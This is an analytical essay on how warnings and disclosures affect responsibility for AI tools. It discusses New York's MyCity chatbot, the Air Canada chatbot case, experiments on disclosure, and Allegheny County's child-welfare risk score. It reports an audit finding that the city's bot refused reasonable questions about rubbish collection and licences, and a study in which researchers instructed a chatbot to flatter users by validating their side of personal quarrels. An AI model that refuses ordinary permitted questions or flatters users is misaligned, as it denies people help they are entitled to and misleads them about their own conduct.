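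New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, shut the chatbot down. While looking for savings in January 2026, he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February. A 2025 law required the city to open an office by June 2026 to assess its algorithms and handle complaints from the public. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office.

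### Three things a warning might shift

People who say that a warning shifts responsibility may mean that it changes who is blamed for an error, who has to check for errors, or who bears the harm. These can shift separately, as they did in New York.

From April 2024, business owners were supposed to double-check every answer the bot gave, which moved almost all the work of checking to them. Owners who need the bot because they don't know a rule can't tell when its answer is wrong. A link to the right page would make checking quick, but The Markup found that the bot often gave no links. Without one, owners had to search the same websites that the bot was supposed to save them from searching.

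It also divided the work wastefully. If 500 owners ask about tips, all 500 must look up a rule that a city lawyer could have checked once. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. For errors about the city's own laws, that is plainly the city. Owners are better placed to check facts about themselves, such as whether their building is small enough for the exception on vouchers.

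Blame is different because two people can both be fully to blame for the same error. A pharmacist who misreads a prescription is no less careless because a nurse should have caught the mistake. Similarly, an owner who took her servers' tips because the bot said she could, after being told not to treat its answers as legal advice, was careless, but that does not make the city less careless. The warning counts against the city in one respect, since it shows that officials expected wrong answers. After March 2024 they also knew some of the subjects the bot got wrong, which made it harder to excuse letting it answer questions about tips.

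Suppose a café owner asks the bot about tips, gets the wrong answer and keeps $60 a week of a server's tips. He loses about $3,100 in a year. The bot's answer doesn't change his rights, so he can recover the money from the owner if he finds out, but otherwise he bears the loss.

The city's disclaimer matters only if the owner then tries to recover her own losses from the city. The city's general website *Terms of use* offer everything "as is", with no warranty of accuracy, and treat anyone who uses the site as having agreed to them. The server never used the site, so he did not agree to them by any standard.

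The owner would have struggled to hold the city responsible even without a disclaimer, because American courts rarely bind a government to an official's wrong advice about the law. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal crop insurer's local agents wrongly told Idaho farmers that its policy would cover their wheat. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court let the insurer refuse to pay because its published regulations excluded that wheat. Since the law already leaves much of the loss with owners, a city has good reason to warn them honestly and to make sure that its advice is right.

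### Assumption of risk

Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, has an old defence called assumption of risk, under which someone who knows about a specific danger and freely chooses to face it cannot claim compensation if it injures them. The classic New York case is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929). A young man broke his kneecap on "The Flopper", a moving belt at Coney Island designed to make people fall. He could see others falling before he stepped on, and the court refused him compensation.

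The defence requires that the person knew of the particular risk, not just that things can go wrong. Murphy knew that the belt would probably throw him, whereas an owner who had read the chatbot's page knew only that the bot might be wrong about something. The page's warning is more like a sign at the fairground gate saying that some rides may cause injury.

The choice must also be free, and courts have not always taken this seriously. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), a Massachusetts worker complained that hatchets might fall on him from a new drying rack. His employer told him, in effect, to use the rack or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court held that he had accepted the risk. Legislatures later abolished the defence for most workplace injuries. Under modern American doctrine, a choice is not voluntary if the defendant's own wrongdoing left the injured person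 no reasonable alternative. The tenant applying for rent aid could make that argument if the housing office had wrongly removed the caseworker.

New York's business owners have a weaker complaint on this point, because nobody made them use the bot and they could still use the city's websites and telephone lines. An owner who understood the risk and was merely too busy to check the bot's answer has accepted some of that risk. She still would not necessarily bear the whole loss, because since 1975 New York has generally treated assumption of risk as a reason to reduce compensation rather than deny it.

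By 2026 users had to accept the bot's limitations before they could ask anything, which looks more like a signed waiver. Courts enforce many waivers but are wary of those that people sign to get an essential service. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from liability that a hospital required on admission, because patients needed treatment and could not bargain. A business chatbot is much less essential than a hospital, so business owners' acceptance might well count as some degree of consent. That acceptance does not extend to a server who loses tips or a tenant whom a landlord turns away, because they neither knew about the risk nor chose it.

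### A warning does not excuse a poor design

American product liability law requires manufacturers both to warn people about foreseeable dangers that users would not otherwise notice and to design products safely. A product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In its influential 1998 summary of the law, the American Law Institute wrote that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

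The Texas Supreme Court applied this in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent label on the tyre warning against this, and it exploded. The manufacturer was still liable, because a stronger design of the tyre's inner edge would have prevented the explosion and competitors were already using one. Some people will always miss or ignore a label, and bystanders may never see it, but a safer tyre protects them all. The rule does not require manufacturers to remove a danger that a product needs in order to work, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife.

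New York could have built its chatbot more safely. Los Angeles closely controlled the content of its chatbots and did not use large language models, according to Offenhartz. New York could also have limited the questions its bot would answer, as it seems to have done after the bad publicity. In April 2024, the city's technology office expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as early as the following week, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break*. If a week was enough, the city could presumably have made those improvements before Adams announced the bot in October 2023. GPT-4, which the city adopted in 2024, had been out for seven months when he announced it.

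A narrower bot is less useful. In 2025 the auditors found that the bot refused to answer reasonable questions about rubbish collection and business licences. But an owner who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. A refusal does much less harm than the city wrongly telling a landlord that he may lock out his tenant.

These rules developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend them to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot resembles a book or a tyre, so a lawsuit against the city on this basis might fail. The moral argument is stronger than the legal one, because the city could change its bot's answers at any time, while a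 publisher cannot change a book it has already sold.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The bot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for two flights and applied in time, but did not get the reduced fare.

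The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was available on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

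At a panel in March 2024, New York's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, alluded to Air Canada's mistake and said, "That can't happen to government." THE CITY, a local newsroom, obtained a recording. That same month, it co-published The Markup's investigation of the city's own bot.

*Moffatt* has limited weight here. It does not bind courts in New York, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. More importantly, the case did not involve a warning on the chatbot. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether they would have protected it. If the chatbot had carried a notice telling customers to double-check its answers, Moffatt would have found it harder to show that relying on it was reasonable.

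The decision is still good authority for the modest point that a deployer is responsible for the information its chatbot gives and cannot treat the software as a separate party. But Moffatt's claim depended on having relied on the bot. A tenant whom a landlord turns away never relied on it and may never learn that it existed, so she ordinarily could not bring this kind of claim, even though she might lose a home and Moffatt lost a few hundred dollars.

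### When a warning should count

An honest warning allows the city to provide an imperfect tool and business owners to take care where it matters. Adults use imperfect things all the time, including weather forecasts and advice from friends, and it would be condescending to forbid them a tool because it sometimes fails. Business owners in particular take risks for a living. Many of them can't afford a lawyer, and their real alternative to the bot at eleven at night may be to guess. A bot that is right nine times in ten could leave them much better off. If a city had to pay for every mistake, it might offer nothing, and those owners would lose out.

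This argument works well for some warnings. A label that says "contains peanuts" identifies the danger in words nearly everybody understands. A shopper with an allergy can easily buy different biscuits, and the person reading the label is usually the one who would fall ill, or a parent. The manufacturer has then done what it reasonably can, and someone who knowingly eats the biscuit has taken on much of the responsibility. A warning should therefore count to the extent that it is specific and reaches the people who would be harmed, and that they understand it and can reasonably avoid the harm.

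The MyCity warning was not specific. A useful one might have told business owners, for example, that the bot had failed 30 of 100 test questions about wages, and given them a phone number to call instead. But a city that knew this would do better to stop the bot from answering questions about wages. A precise warning about a fault the deployer can fix is mostly evidence that the deployer should have fixed it. Precise warnings suit known faults that the deployer cannot reasonably fix, such as a delay of a few days before new rules appear in the bot's sources.

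Owners' understanding is harder to judge. The warning was worded simply enough, and by 2026 nobody could use the bot without accepting its limitations, but clicking to accept them doesn't show that an owner understood them. The city also undercut the warning by promoting the bot as a source of trusted information. In 2024 the warning was at the bottom of the page while the bot took "center stage" on the city's business homepage, as Entrepreneur reported. Owners could avoid the harm fairly easily when the bot supplied a link, but it was much harder when it didn't.

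The later warnings probably shifted some responsibility for a business owner's own losses to the owner. If she missed a deadline because she never opened the link beneath an answer, she could fairly bear part of the loss.

No change of wording could have done the same for the workers, tenants and customers. Even if the city had put up posters in every restaurant kitchen, a server could have protected his tips only if he knew that his boss had asked the bot about them. The city should have stopped the bot from answering questions where a mistake would mainly hurt someone other than the person asking, and shown owners text checked by a lawyer instead.

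The city now proposes to require more than disclosure from private companies. A draft rule of October 2026, described by Sundaram (2026) in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, would require businesses to tell customers when they use an automated system, offer them a person to talk to, and avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation. Disclosing the chatbot would not excuse a company that broke the rule on incorrect information, because disclosure would be a separate duty.

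## Experiments on what disclosure does

New York rewrote its chatbot's warning at least twice, and nobody reported whether the changes made business owners more careful. Experiments can measure such effects by giving a warning to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who got none. The best-known experiments concern human advisers who stand to gain from the advice they give.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

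In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of jars of coins. They divided the 147 participants into advisers and estimators. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received a written suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew the range of possible values.

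Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the conflicts in the second group were disclosed in bold type under the adviser's suggestion. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for the six jars, whose true average value was $18.16.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
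|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their errors grew significantly. Their earnings also fell, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

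Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call "moral licensing". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Students tended to underestimate the value of the coin jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses missed by more. A second experiment, which had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, largely avoided this problem. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was hidden and $255,394 when they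 had to disclose it. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

Some laboratory experiments have produced results favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect, and argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A housing office has no competitors, so its applicants lack the protection that competition may offer.

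It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The officials who deploy a chatbot can feel guilt, even though the chatbot can't, and posting a warning might relieve that guilt and make them feel freer to release a tool they know to be unreliable. New York's conduct fits that explanation, but it also fits ordinary haste, and nobody has tested the idea on people who deploy AI.

### Trusting advice less and following it more

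Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with "choosers", who picked one of two dice lotteries. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in a pilot preferred it. But in most pairs, the adviser would win a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B.

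When these advisers disclosed their interest, 76 per cent of choosers took B, compared with 42 per cent when they did not. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, those told of the interest trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but found refusing more uncomfortable. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, where saying no becomes awkward once both people know what one of them wants.

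The stakes were small, with a $20 voucher as the top prize, so choosers lost little by giving in. When the researchers repeated the experiment, mostly with students, and raised the top prize to $50, the effect was larger: 30 per cent took B without disclosure and 75 per cent with it. In another experiment, 75 per cent took B when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 53 per cent did when they learned of it from the written instructions and the adviser didn't know they had.

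A banner on a website should therefore create much less pressure than an official who presents the system in person. A caseworker might tell the tenant that her office will lose its funding unless enough applicants agree to automated scoring, then wait while the tenant reads the form. She would be honest, but she would also make it harder for the tenant to refuse. Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure if they could decide in private or change their minds later, and a housing office could easily offer both.

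### Agreeing without reading

All this assumes that people notice the disclosure, but nobody in the PAMPer survey had noticed it. Online, people often skip the terms even when shown them.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken the average adult about half an hour to read. Three-quarters skipped it by choosing a quick way to join, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three per cent accepted the terms, and 98 per cent missed clauses that let the company share their data with the National Security Agency and their employers, and take their first-born child as payment.

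Nobody thinks these people consented to give up a child. But the experiment is weaker evidence about short warnings, since a sentence above a chat box takes a few seconds to read. It also concerned a trivial decision, and a tenant may read a letter about her rent much more carefully than the terms of a social network.

Reading a warning may not be enough either. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. For the population of the United States, which was 281 million, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million. Some students were told that the suggestions came from a person trying to make them answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.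 This gives little hope that more specific warnings will solve the problem, because it is hard to be much more specific than naming the direction of the bias.

### Warnings about AI

Recent experiments have tested warnings on AI systems, with mixed results. The most encouraging results come from Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Across three experiments, 616 participants checked images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Most had help from an AI system that made errors in only one direction, either missing cases or finding too many. After 60 samples, participants classified another 25 without help, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up the system's bias.

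People who read that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its wrong suggestions less, and acquired less of its bias, than people who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people acquired. Even so, in the third experiment people with AI support made more mistakes than people who worked alone, so for this task, removing the faulty system protected people better than warning them about it.

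Participants could at least look at each sample and judge for themselves, but people often have no such check. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. The other two warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this can damage relationships and well-being.

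The mild banner had no detectable effect. The stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did not reliably make them less convinced they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates the contrast. The stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a true reduction in that belief of up to about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The labels may have helped slightly, but they clearly did not help much.

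*Always Check Important Information!* reports three more experiments, on scientific texts written by AI. The type of disclaimer did not affect how readers perceived the text, and readers found the text no less credible when told about AI's limitations instead of its strengths.

Together, these results suggest that a warning helps most when people can check an answer themselves, though this is a guess because the experiments differed in many other ways. If it is right, New York's warnings probably did little for owners who didn't already know the rule. The experiments mostly measured trust and behaviour, so they provide little evidence on whether a warning improves anyone's understanding of what a system can and cannot do.

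### Where blame goes when a machine cannot bear it

The closest evidence on blame comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, its deployer and the AI system itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

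Some of the blame moved to the victim or the user as well as the deployer. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Even a small shift of blame to the victim can be costly. Under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who is 1 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers nothing, whereas under comparative negligence the same victim would recover $99,000.

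Nguyen and colleagues did not vary whether anybody had received a warning, so their experiment cannot show that warnings shift blame. They probably do, since "she was told to double-check" gives a juror an obvious reason to blame the user. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of jurors the same case, with a warning in only one version.

### Accepting a decision after losing

A deployer might hope that informing people does something better than make them cautious, and leads those who opposed a decision to accept it as fair. Political scientists call this "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to encourage it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

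The study's 181 participants, recruited online, voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system. Separately, about half saw a display that placed other participants along a line from opposition to support, and could listen to them describe the experiences behind their views. Everyone then saw a decision that went against their vote.

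Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and just missed statistical significance. The display did not measurably change people's support for the policies, so they seem to have trusted the process more without being persuaded to favor its results.

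The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process reacted worse to losing. An agency that consults residents at length and then overrules them would probably see the same reaction.

These findings are hard to use to justify a deployment, mainly because the decisions were not real. The researchers chose which profiles to display so that everyone would lose and the average support would match a result fixed in advance. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Also, nobody's wages depended on the votes, and the comparison group got little more than the result and a short justification, which is an easy standard to beat.

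This was a reasonable way to study losing, and the recorded voices were genuine, but it meant that the participants' trust was partly mistaken. One person suspected that the percentages "were not real", but was reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles. Another, who had not seen the display, complained that the process was "rigged". That complaint was correct, and the display had made other people less likely to reach the same conclusion.

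Legitimacy depends on facts that people can get wrong, such as who decided, whether objections could have changed the result, and how the system treats people. If people know these facts and still accept the decision, their acceptance is some evidence that the process was fair, and it makes a town easier to live in. If they accept it because of a persuasive display, their acceptance shows how well the display worked rather than whether the process was fair.

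The experiment offers some hope. After an honest vote on street cameras, a city could use the software to let residents on the losing side hear why their neighbours voted as they did, which might make them resent the result less. But a city that had already signed a contract for the cameras could use the same software to make residents feel that the decision was their own.

### Disclosure for people who can act on it

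Most of these results fit an argument that the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book. They argue that laws requiring disclosure to ordinary people rarely work and often cannot be fixed. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read, understand and use it, and any of these steps can fail. Simplifying one form doesn't help much, because people face hundreds of them and many would rather not make the decision at all. In their view, the laws survive because they look helpful, cost governments little and offend almost nobody, but they can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

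Their critics point out that a disclosure can work even if few ordinary people study it. A popular example is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display since 1998. Diners can read a single letter at a glance, and restaurants have a reason to earn an A. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. But Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) showed that the fall in admissions could not be reliably attributed to the grades. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, and illness later fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A simple grade can still inform diners, but its most famous health benefit is doubtful.

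The case for disclosure is stronger when journalists use the information. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register. James Hamilton (1995) found that the heaviest polluters were more likely to appear in the news, and that companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Residents near a factory could therefore benefit without reading the register themselves. After Amsterdam disclosed its AI model for detecting welfare fraud, reporters used the files in a similar way.

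Outside audits also appear to have changed AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The worst of the three was wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested new versions, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies that the original audit had not named still misclassified 23 and 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicity made a difference, though the comparison covers only five companies, and the two unnamed ones had no earlier results to show whether they had improved too.

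An auditor can find such errors without explaining how the software works, which makes this kind of disclosure especially useful for opaque systems. A housing office might help its tenants more by giving researchers access to its model and past decisions than by sending a clearer letter. This does not refute Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint about disclosures meant for ordinary people. An audit also does not obtain consent, since it may make a model fairer without giving tenants any chance to refuse the model.

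### Which effects researchers have shown for AI

Much of the case against disclosure for AI still rests on experiments about something else.

| Possible effect | Evidence from AI systems | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A warning lowers trust | Yes, slightly, for a flattering chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Yes, for human advisers |
| A warning reduces harmful influence | Yes for an image task, but no reliable effect on personal quarrels | Mixed |
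| Publishing test results leads companies to fix faults | Some, from face-analysis software | Yes, for factory pollution |
| Hearing from others makes losers trust a decision more | Only with AI as the tool, in decisions about work policy (Fulay and colleagues) | Not covered here |
| Disclosure makes the discloser behave worse | None | Yes, for human advisers |
| Disclosure presses people to comply | None | Yes, for advice given face to face |
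| People agree to terms they have not read | None | Yes, for a social network |
| A warning moves blame to the user or victim | None, though blame on an AI can move to them (Nguyen and colleagues) | Not covered here |

Almost all participants who received a warning were the people it was meant to protect, unlike the users of New York's chatbot. In a welfare office, a caseworker may see a banner about a model's errors every morning, but the family whose file she is reading never sees it, so the warning protects the family only if it changes what the caseworker does.

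## Allegheny County's child welfare score: community meetings, an ethics review and no individual consent

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline staff see a risk score for each reported family, but the family doesn't. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the score since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) held community meetings about the tool, commissioned an ethics review and published a great deal of information, but it did not ask the families for permission.

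### From a phone call to a score

A teacher might call the hotline because a child keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener takes down the details and enters everyone involved into the county's case system. With one click, the screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates a child's future risk from the family's records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which audited the tool, notes in *The Devil is in the Details* that the tool does not cover allegations of abuse or severe neglect, because the county must investigate those anyway.

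According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the records come from 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and county jail bookings. The model uses more than 100 factors to score each child from 1 to 20. If a report concerns several children, the screener sees only the highest score.

The first version estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again if it didn't. The second version, in use since December 2018, dropped the estimate of repeat reports. A high score therefore predicts that a court will remove the child. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The likelihood of removal can differ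 from the likelihood of harm, since courts may leave some children in dangerous homes and remove others who would have been safe.

A supervisor makes the final decision. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but the supervisor can overrule them.

The county's researchers measured accuracy by, in effect, comparing pairs of children, one who later entered foster care and one who did not. The first version gave the higher score to the child who later entered care about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The county had earlier published a higher figure, which it corrected because the researchers had made a technical mistake in dividing the data.

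The argument for the tool depends on how screeners performed without it. They could already look up the records but found it hard to make sense of them all. They had dismissed reports about one in four of the children the model would have flagged for investigation. The county had also investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 per cent of those investigations led to foster care within two years.

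### What the county published and whom it met

| Date | What the county did |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Invited bids to design the tool, received 15 and chose a team led by Auckland University of Technology |
| Early in the project | Held three meetings with "key external stakeholders" and funders |
| Later in the project | Held three open community meetings |
| April 2017 | Published the method, the ethics review and its reply |
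| January 2018 | Published an outside evaluation of how it had introduced the tool |
| April 2019 | Published an outside evaluation of the tool's effects, and the method for the second version |

The county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to the open meetings to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), an outside evaluation, describes "considerable effort" to inform people about the county's decision and reports that community stakeholders liked the presentations. The meetings were partly consultation and partly notice, and nobody who attended could refuse the tool.

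The public could not read the ethics review until eight months after the launch. Shortly before the launch, The Chronicle of Social Change reported that county officials had not yet read it.

### What the ethics reviewers said about consent

The reviewers were Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of social welfare at the University of California, Berkeley. NCCPR (2022), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, objects that one reviewer was a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators. Irene de Haan, a member of the design team, also worked at the University of Auckland. The reviewers could only advise, and they were less independent than the boards that review emergency trials, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

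Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, do not claim that families consent. They think it is difficult, "perhaps impossible", to design good consent procedures for this kind of model, because it uses data for purposes other than the original one. People also often had no choice about handing over the data, either because the law required it or because they needed a service. They give three reasons for going ahead without consent:

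1. A call about a child gives the county at least some grounds to look further. If it scored every child at birth, it would have no such grounds to override the usual assumptions about consent.
2. Scoring only after a call means looking into fewer families' records.
3. If the county may already use these records when a call comes in, the tool is just a more effective way of doing something permitted. They add that this holds only as far as a diligent screener could, in principle, have obtained the same information.

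The county's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) addressed consent under the heading "Consent and privacy not considered to be areas of concern". The county argued that the tool used only data that screeners could already see, that the county owned the data, and that only the people who already made these decisions would see the result.

This dismisses the problem too quickly, because the score is new information even though the records are old. A screener could open every record but could not work out how more than 100 factors had predicted foster care in thousands of earlier cases. A father who sought publicly funded addiction treatment gave the clinic his details to get well, much as the Havasupai donors gave blood for diabetes research. He may not have expected the county to use those details to estimate whether he would lose his child.

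The first reason is much stronger. Asking permission from parents just accused of neglect would make little sense, because those with the most to hide would refuse and their children would bear the risk. The tool therefore needs a justification other than the parents' consent, which makes it more important to know who helped decide to use it.

### Is it wrong not to use the most accurate tool?

Dare and Gambrill's best-known argument is that a model's errors should be compared with the mistakes screeners already make, because screeners decide about children every day with or without a model. A more accurate method wrongly flags fewer families and overlooks fewer children in danger. Dare and Gambrill conclude that rejecting the most accurate tool would itself raise "significant ethical issues", and they find it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using it.

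Dare and Gambrill are right to compare the tool with screeners' unaided judgement. Nobody consented to that either, and a county that keeps a worse method because it is familiar may leave children in danger. But their conclusion that it would be unethical not to use the more accurate method is too strong. The county could probably predict neglect even better by reading parents' text messages, and hardly anyone would think it unethical not to. Rules about privacy and consent exist partly to forbid methods that work. Dare and Gambrill implicitly accept this when they object to scoring every child at birth, even though that might find endangered children whom nobody has reported.

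The tool could predict removals very well and still be unfair if officials are quicker to remove children from some families than from others with the same problems. The county replies that removals are reasonably independent of its staff because a judge decides each one, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. Its researchers found that children with a score of 20 were about 21 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury. The scores evidently reflect some real danger, but this result cannot show that they are equally reliable for every kind of family.

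There may be no single most accurate tool. The ACLU found that the designers could have made this one less discriminatory, by building it differently or changing how it presented results to screeners, without any meaningful loss of accuracy. It also found that the tool could label households with disabled people as higher risk. The ACLU asked the county and the designers to comment on its analysis and says it never received a response. When several designs are about equally accurate, someone has to choose between them on other grounds, and the families have an interest in that choice.

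### Professionals in place of families

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined how agencies write down what communities tell them. They analysed 22 documents about three American deployments, eight of them about Allegheny's tool. Both researchers coded every document in five categories and settled disagreements by discussion:

- whether community members appear in direct quotations, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all
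- which words describe their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition"
- how officials justify their decisions
- where community views appear, for example in the main text or an appendix
- which views that people expressed elsewhere are missing

Pandey and Saxena found that the "stakeholders" named in Allegheny's documents were mostly professionals: DHS staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents described families as people whose data the county held, but never as participants. Pandey and Saxena call this "proxy substitution".

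Professionals can be good advocates. A lawyer who has represented 200 parents may understand the system better than any one of them. But the lawyer will not lose a child if a score is wrong, and a service provider may depend on the county for funding.

Pandey and Saxena also make the county's record look slightly worse than it was. They quote the county's description of the three early meetings with stakeholders but leave out the next sentence, which describes the three open meetings. The county's account of the open meetings mentions only invited groups, so investigated families may have been absent from those too, but a parent could have attended without an invitation.

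Pandey and Saxena argue more broadly that official records leave out demands not to deploy a system. They call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify societies to administer them. An agency has to prove that it consulted people, so it records whatever fits its existing categories, such as attendance figures and comments on data security, and a demand not to use the system at all fits none of them. At Allegheny's meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena found no official record of a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

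If they are right, better meeting records won't solve the problem. They think communities need to have a legal power of refusal before any consultation begins. In their view, Oakland's surveillance law partly provides that power and Detroit's does not.

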